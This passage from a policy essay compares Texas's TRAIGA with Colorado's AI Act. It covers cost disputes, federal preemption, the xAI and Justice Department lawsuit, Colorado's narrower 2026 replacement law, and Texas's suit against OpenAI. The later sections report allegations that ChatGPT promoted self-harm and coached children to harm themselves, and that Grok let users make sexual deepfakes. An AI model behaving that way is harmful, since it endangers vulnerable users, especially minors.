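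Critics gave few figures, and those were largely inconclusive. In spring 2025, the libertarian magazine Reason attacked such bills in *Texas Could Blow Its Shot at Leading the AI Revolution*, which put the compliance cost of a similar Virginia bill at nearly $30 million for the state's whole AI sector. That is small next to Virginia's economy, which produces more than $700 billion a year, but it could still include a heavy burden on a few start-ups. Colorado's defenders were weakest on this point. Rodriguez admitted that he had consulted the technology industry at length but had probably not done enough work with "the small mom and pop startup industries".

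Weiser (2025) accepted part of the case on cost. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, he asked legislators in May to delay the act by a year. He wanted developers to do the impact assessments and thought deployers might begin by just disclosing their use of AI. He also wanted start-ups to be exempt. He said supervising every deployer would be a "massive enforcement challenge for our department". By September he was saying the law "warrants revision as soon as possible". But he did not want the Texas arrangement. He still favoured testing and transparency for high-risk systems, and he thought risk assessments could be useful without being complicated or very expensive.

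Opponents treated Colorado's repeated attempts to amend the act as proof that the idea was bad; *Reason* described the state as "cleaning up the mess ever since". Rodriguez blamed lobbying. *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (Woodruff, 2026) quotes him telling a Senate committee that opponents had spent enough to build a new wing on the Capitol. The money may explain why the opposition was so persistent, but it does not explain why Weiser, who would have had to enforce the law, found much of it unworkable.

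By August 2025, even the Colorado act's defenders were proposing to narrow it. Rodriguez and his allies put forward the AI Sunshine Act, which he later described as cutting the law down to "pure disclosures and a right to correct". It dropped the risk assessments and the duty of care, though it would have made developers share responsibility when their systems broke existing law. The proposal was closer to Texas's law than either side acknowledged. Both would have left discrimination largely to existing law, and the main difference was whether people would be told that AI had been used to judge them.

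### How light is the Texas law?

How much of a burden TRAIGA places on companies depends a good deal on who is attorney general. Ferraro and Saber expected many investigations but few punishments, partly because few businesses fall outside the law. It applies to anyone who does business in Texas or makes a product that Texans use, and it defines AI to include much more than chatbots. They also noted that the attorney general had begun a campaign in June 2024 against the misuse of Texans' data by technology and AI companies, and predicted that he would "readily" use his new powers. A state that copied TRAIGA's text might therefore see much less enforcement than Texas, or more. Colorado's law imposed heavier duties, but companies could plan for them.

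The free-market right was divided over the law. When Capriglione filed the rewrite in March 2025, Thierer praised it in Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas* as a "sensible course correction" and a sign of a new direction for Republican-led states. After the bill passed, he said in R Street Institute's *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill* that it had improved but "still represents excessive regulation of AI commerce and speech", and he expected a court challenge. Representative Brian Harrison, a Texas Republican, told NY1 that a "hyper regulatory approach" would put the country at a disadvantage against China.

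In spring 2025, Texas Policy Research's *Texas Lawmakers Tackle AI* objected to the growth of government, citing twenty new state employees and an enforcement regime that "mirrors interventionist models from California and Colorado". The comparison with Colorado is hard to defend after the March rewrite, which removed the duty of care and the impact assessments. The legislature's official estimate, *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (McGinty, 2025), put the cost at $24.9 million over two years, less than a hundredth of one per cent of the Texas budget. Texas Policy Research had a better point when it asked for an expiry date and for exemptions for small businesses and open-source developers, since a small firm can receive an investigative demand as easily as a large one.

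In 2026 Texas Policy Research claimed support from a national report, the American Consumer Institute's *The AI Terrible Ten*. The report's summary offers only limited support. It ranks Colorado's act first among the ten worst state policies and leaves Texas off the list, but the states it praises are Montana and Utah. Thierer, too, recommended Montana's "right to compute" law, which protects people's ability to use computing resources. These critics consider Texas's law better than Colorado's, but not the one other states should copy.

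Supporters also argued that a light law attracts business. Dunmoyer told the Senate committee that companies were leaving states that had legislated too fast, but Texas Scorecard's account of his testimony doesn't name any. The same article mentions Apple's February 2025 announcement of a national investment plan of more than $500 billion, which included AI work in Texas. At that time, the bill before the legislature was still HB 1709. Apple may have expected it to fail, but the company could not have been responding to a lighter bill that nobody had filed yet.

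### A Republican case for state regulation

Capriglione's law gave him standing to oppose the federal moratorium from inside his own party. He told IAPP that the proposals were too vague and too prescriptive, and might stop cities from approving data centres. He said Congress had failed for years to pass anything on subjects this technical and was a long way from protecting his constituents. In June 2025 he joined legislators from Virginia and Utah in opposing the moratorium, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers Oppose Ban on State AI Laws* (2025). The Dallas Express reported that State Senator Angela Paxton, another Texas Republican, warned that the moratorium would make the state's protections "moot".

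In June, Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Texas nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, made the familiar federalist argument to The Texas Tribune (2025) that states are laboratories whose laws Congress can later draw on. Weiser, a Democrat, reached a similar position. He said in his September speech that the ten-year moratorium was far too long and that companies might read it as exempting any use of AI from ordinary state law.

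TRAIGA shows that a Republican legislature can pass an AI law by large majorities in both chambers. It is less clear whether it shows that states regulate sensibly when left alone. If Robert Brown was right about the wish to placate Congress, federal pressure deserves some of the credit, at least for the later trimming of the bill.

Thierer rejected the laboratory argument in his September testimony. He said it fails when one or two large states impose their rules on everyone, because national companies comply with the strictest. He said Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating policy, but he had also said that Texas's bill dealt with matters "better addressed at the federal level anyway". Texas Policy Research's *Why Texas Should Welcome a Federal Pause on State AI Laws* likewise sided with Congress, against sixteen Texas senators from both parties.

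Like Thierer, Rodriguez thinks companies apply the strictest state's rules everywhere. He said in January 2026 that industry "tends to go with the stronger rule", giving website cookie notices as an example. If they are right, copying Texas would bring national companies little relief while any large state kept a stricter law, so they would still have a motive to ask Congress for preemption. The Texas model offers most to local businesses, since a landlord who rents only in Dallas, for example, has no reason to follow Colorado's rules.

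Fear of becoming an outlier directly influenced Connecticut's debate. Senator James Maroney, who had inspired the Colorado bill, argued in 2025 that guardrails and innovation need not be at odds, according to MultiState's *Dueling Approaches Shape Connecticut's AI Policy*. He was defending his own bill and did not compare the Texas and Colorado laws point by point. Early that year, MultiState's *The Return of Connecticut's SB 2* had suggested that Colorado's law and similar bills in Texas, Maryland and Virginia might ease Governor Lamont's worry about being an outlier. Then Texas rewrote its bill and Virginia's governor vetoed his state's. By May, Lamont was again saying he worried that Connecticut would be "stricter and broader than most", MultiState's *Connecticut's AI Bill Sheds Major Mandates* reported, and Maroney's bill had lost its main requirements. Maroney said he was disappointed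 not to have built a bigger coalition. Texas's rewrite had probably weakened his case just by leaving Connecticut with one fewer ally.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Several of these disputes are about facts. Researchers could measure what an impact assessment costs a firm of sixty people and how often one reveals bias the firm would have missed. They could count the Texas attorney general's demands and how many end in a penalty. They could also check whether national companies extend the strictest state's rules to everyone. In 2025 both camps argued these points largely from anecdote, and legislators choosing between the models had little other evidence.

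Even with better data, states would still have to judge who should bear the loss when software unintentionally treats people unfairly. Polis thought it wrong to hold a company responsible for such a result, while Colorado's defenders thought it worse to leave the loss with the person who missed out on the job or the flat. Seligman's claim that people have a right to know why a machine turned them down does not depend on how many of those decisions are unlawful. How much variation among state laws to tolerate is also a matter of judgment. Capriglione would accept a lot to protect Texans before Congress acts, and Thierer would accept very little.

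## What became of the two laws, and has any state copied Texas?

Colorado's legislators tried to amend their law in 2025 but only postponed it. Rodriguez gave up on his first amending bill, SB 25-318, in May, because business groups and consumer advocates could not agree on it. In August Polis called a special session, mainly to close a budget gap, and put the AI law on the agenda. Rodriguez tried again with the AI Sunshine Act. Talks broke down over how much liability developers should bear, so he cut the bill to a single provision delaying the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

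### xAI and the Justice Department go to court

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued on 9 April 2026 to stop the Colorado AI Act from taking effect. The company claimed that the act compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague in places and denied people equal protection (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). On 24 April the US Justice Department asked to join the case, but only on the equal-protection claim.

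The department argued first that liability for disparate impact forces companies to discriminate. A landlord who fears a lawsuit because his screening tool rejects too many Black applicants might add points to their scores, which would be intentional racial discrimination. But he could instead drop a variable that doesn't help predict unpaid rent, without treating anyone differently. The act also probably covered only disparities that civil-rights law already prohibited. If a court had accepted the department's argument in full, it would also have cast doubt on much of federal disparate-impact law, including the rule from *Griggs*, which Congress wrote into statute in 1991.

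The department's other argument was narrower. Colorado's definition of discrimination excluded systems used solely to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, and the department said this allowed companies to discriminate on purpose. Colorado could have met that objection by deleting one clause.

No court decided either point. On 27 April the judge accepted an agreement between xAI and Attorney General Weiser. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* quotes the terms, which bar Weiser from starting enforcement or an investigation over anything that happens up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI had not yet filed that request. The order also covers any law that replaced the act in the same legislative session.

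Lawyers have read this arrangement differently. Davis Wright Tremaine calculated that xAI had to file by 11 June, whereas Cooper and colleagues understood that it would file after Weiser finished writing his rules. They also said Weiser's promise protected only xAI, although the passage Davis Wright Tremaine quotes contains no such limit. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended and the case still open on 8 October. If nothing changes, Colorado's new law could take effect in January while the only official who can enforce it is barred from doing so, at least against xAI.

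### Colorado's replacement

Polis signed that new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, five weeks after xAI sued. The lawsuit added pressure, but long before it was filed, Polis had set up a working group to revise the act, and Davis Wright Tremaine traces the bill to that group. Both chambers passed the bill by large majorities.

The 2026 Colorado law drops the duty of care, the risk-management programme, the impact assessments and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. It applies to "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result. Developers must still give deployers documentation on a system's uses, training data and limitations. From 1 January 2027 deployers must:

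- tell people beforehand that they use such a system, for which a prominent public notice is enough;
- explain an adverse decision, and the system's part in it, within 30 days;
- let the person correct factual errors in the personal data behind the decision;
- offer a review by a trained person with authority to overturn the decision, so far as that is commercially reasonable.

An offer on much worse terms can count as an adverse decision, so a lender cannot avoid these duties by approving an applicant at an unaffordable rate.

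Under the 2026 law, the landlord with the biased screening tool would have to post a notice and explain each rejection, but would no longer have to check the tool for discrimination. An applicant whose file wrongly listed an eviction could have it corrected, but the right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. A reviewer who looks at rejections one at a time could easily miss the gap between Black and white applicants, because it does not show up in any one applicant's file. The law is therefore much better suited to catching mistakes about individuals than to catching the kind of bias Colorado set out to prevent in 2024.

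Zweifel-Keegan (2026) pointed out in *A view from DC* that the new law's duties apply to organisations of any size, including nonprofits. The old exemption for small deployers would have little effect now, because the new law has dropped the duties it covered.

Colorado has moved some way towards Texas. It now leaves discrimination to existing civil-rights law, and the attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks a cure is possible. Colorado may not have copied this period from TRAIGA, because its own privacy law once had a 60-day cure period. It is also weaker than the Texas version, because the attorney general can skip it for knowing or repeated violations and it expires in 2030.

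Still, Colorado's 2026 law is a third approach. Texas requires no notice, explanation or human review from most private companies, while Colorado does not require proof of intent. People can sue for discrimination under Colorado's existing civil-rights law, and the new act requires courts to divide liability between developer and deployer according to fault. It also voids contracts in which one of them tries to shift that liability to the other. The title of PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) is fair about notice and appeals, but Colorado did retreat on preventing discrimination. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* more exactly described the change as replacing a broad anti-discrimination framework with narrower requirements focused on transparency.

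The new law has probably also removed most of the Justice Department's case by dropping the requirement that companies prevent disparate impact. xAI could still argue that the required notices and explanations are compelled speech. It has brought a similar challenge to California's law on disclosing training data, but by April a federal district court had refused to block that law and xAI's appeal was pending.

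### A fight over the rules

By 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect, the attorney general must adopt rules on what companies disclose after an adverse decision. Weiser published a first draft on 11 August. It would extend duties to "midstream" developers and set detailed standards for when AI materially influences a decision and what counts as meaningful human review, according to the privacy-law blog Byte Back (2026). The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* listed a revised draft as due by 23 September, but the draft did not appear until 6 October, which left companies less than three months to prepare.

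Business groups asked for more time to comply at the public hearing on 26 October, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted at least twelve months after the final rules. In a letter accompanying the October draft, Weiser had said he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. The Chamber's Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that this promise does not bind later decisions or define those terms. He also complained that the state had published no estimate of what the rules would cost. The privacy group EPIC, with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, asked for stronger rules.

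Crenshaw was right to doubt the promise. Term limits require Weiser to leave office in January 2027, days after the law takes effect, so his successor will decide how strictly to enforce it. The policy is also less like Texas's law than the word "intentional" suggests. Weiser was talking about companies that deliberately ignore their duties, such as an employer that knows it owes an explanation and doesn't send one. Nobody would have to show that the employer meant to discriminate.

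Colorado also passed a chatbot law, HB 26-1263, which takes effect on the same day. Operators must estimate users' ages, protect teenagers from sexual content and have a protocol for responding when users mention suicide or self-harm. TRAIGA's ban on inciting self-harm requires no such precautions.

### TRAIGA's first eleven months

Texas has been slow to set up the institutions that TRAIGA created. In August 2026, more than seven months after the law took effect, state chief information officer Tony Sauerhoff said that appointments to the AI council were still pending, as Industry Insider's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies* reported.

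The six agencies in that headline are using a sandbox created by another Texas law, SB 1964, which lets government bodies test AI in isolated computer environments. They are therefore not evidence that TRAIGA's own sandbox, which is for private companies, is working. Industry Insider mentions TRAIGA's sandbox but names no participants. A modest part of TRAIGA is further along. Sauerhoff's department has published a standard notice that agencies can use to tell people they are dealing with AI.

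It is unclear whether the attorney general's complaint page, due by 1 September 2026, has opened. The page depends on specific funding, so its absence would not necessarily breach the law. But without it, the law's supporters would lose much of their answer to critics who said that citizens should be able to sue.

The attorney general does not appear to have brought any public case under TRAIGA, but he may still be using the law. He can demand information without announcing it, and violations that companies cure in time never reach court.

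### Why Texas sued OpenAI under other laws

The best test so far came on 23 October 2026, when Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state alleges that ChatGPT "promotes self-harm to users while falsely representing its safety". TRAIGA has a prohibition covering self-harm, but Paxton did not use it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026), his petition has two counts, one under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, the state's general consumer-protection law, and the other under a law on children's online safety.

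The most likely reason Texas sued OpenAI under its deceptive-trade law rather than TRAIGA is TRAIGA's intent standard. Texas would have to prove that OpenAI developed or deployed ChatGPT with the intent to encourage self-harm, and nothing in the reported allegations suggests that anyone at the company wanted users to hurt themselves. The deceptive-trade law is far easier to use. *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026) explains that, on the state's reading, it can pursue a misleading statement even if no consumer relied on it or was harmed by it. Timing may also have mattered. Some of the deaths in the petition date from 2025, before TRAIGA took effect, and TRAIGA would have required Paxton to give OpenAI 60 days' notice. He was running for the US Senate and sued eleven days before the election.

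Paxton chose the older law even though its maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation, compared with $200,000 under TRAIGA. His choice suggests that TRAIGA's high penalties are of little use when its violations are so hard to prove.

*Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Texas has asked the court to bar minors from ChatGPT and to require a court-approved evaluator to clear each new OpenAI model before its release. The evaluator requirement goes further than Colorado's 2024 act, which never required developers to get outside approval before releasing a model. OpenAI replied that it works continually to improve its safeguards and would prefer policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company".

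OpenAI competes with Musk, who was funding Paxton's Senate campaign. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that Texas had taken no action against Musk over Grok, which had let users make sexual deepfakes, while California had opened an investigation. TRAIGA's sole-intent test for deepfakes would have made it a poor tool for that case too. Still, the contrast with the OpenAI suit gives companies reason to worry about enforcement that depends so heavily on one elected official.

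Nathan Johnson won the Texas attorney general's office on 3 November, the first Democrat to do so in almost 30 years (Klibanoff, 2026, *Nathan Johnson wins Texas attorney general’s office in big upset*). He and his Republican opponent, Mayes Middleton, both voted for TRAIGA in the state Senate, where all 31 members supported it. Johnson will inherit the OpenAI case and could add a TRAIGA claim to it, though he would face the same problem of proving intent.

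Democrats also won the offices of governor and lieutenant governor, according to Klibanoff and Mahajan's *Democrats seize power in Texas, ending decades of GOP dominance* (2026). If the seats on the AI council are still empty in January, the new governor and lieutenant governor will fill five of the seven. Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas* reports that the new governor and attorney general pledged more regulation of industry and more consumer protection. TRAIGA originated as a red-state law, but its first serious use may therefore come from politicians who never wanted light regulation.

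### Has anyone copied it?

No state appears to have enacted TRAIGA's intent standard for discrimination, though several Republican-led states have rejected Colorado's approach or written their own AI laws.

Virginia is the clearest case of a state rejecting Colorado's model. On 24 March 2025 Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed HB 2094, a bill on high-risk AI much like Colorado's. He argued that existing laws protected consumers from discrimination and that the bill would burden a fast-changing industry. Capriglione had filed his rewritten Texas bill only ten days earlier, and Youngkin did not propose a Texas-style law instead.

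Montana's Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed in April 2025, also predates TRAIGA and mostly restrains government. The state must show that any limit on private use of computing resources, including an AI rule, is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The act requires a risk-management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure, but it has no list of banned uses like TRAIGA's.

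Utah had a sandbox before Texas did. Its 2024 AI law created an office of AI policy and a "learning laboratory" in which companies can test products under relaxed rules, so a state that sets up a sandbox now could be copying either state. Utah has since regulated mental-health chatbots, and in 2026 legislators there and in Nebraska proposed making the largest developers publish plans for protecting public safety and children. Nebraska also considered a bill in 2025 that closely resembled Colorado's original act.

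Tennessee legislators considered a harsher bill that would make it a felony to knowingly train AI to encourage suicide or to form emotional relationships with users. As under TRAIGA, liability would depend on the developer's state of mind. But knowledge is usually easier to prove than the intent TRAIGA requires, and TRAIGA imposes only civil penalties.

After failed attempts in 2024 and 2025, Connecticut now has an AI law, which doesn't resemble TRAIGA either. Its first obligations began on 1 October 2026. Mills reported that employers giving the notice federal law requires before mass layoffs must now disclose whether AI played a part.

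Colorado's new approach is more widely shared. California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027 and also require notice beforehand and information afterwards. They go further by generally requiring businesses to let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal it to a human who can overturn it. But they cover only larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data, and only systems that replace human judgement almost entirely, as Zweifel-Keegan explained. California developed its rules under its own privacy law, so the similarity does not show that it copied Colorado.

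Other states have had little time to copy Texas. Most legislatures have met for only one regular session since TRAIGA took effect, and they had no record of enforcement to study. State attorneys general may also have concluded that they don't need such a law. On 14 October 2026, eight states, including Iowa, Kansas, Idaho and Montana, filed separate lawsuits accusing OpenAI of letting ChatGPT coach children to harm themselves, according to Bot Mutiny. Seven of the eight have Republican attorneys general, and Texas sued nine days later.

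Federal pressure ought to have made the Texas model more attractive. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that singled out Colorado's act, claiming that it would force AI models to "produce false results" to avoid unequal outcomes. The Texas law is much less exposed to that objection because it punishes discrimination only when it is intentional. Trump also told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The consumer group Public Citizen pointed out that the order cannot override state law by itself, and attempts in Congress to do so had failed as of April 2026, according to Cooper and colleagues. By then the Commerce Department had missed a March deadline to publish a list of state laws it considered onerous, so legislators who wanted to avoid conflict with the federal government had little guidance beyond the order's criticism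 of Colorado.
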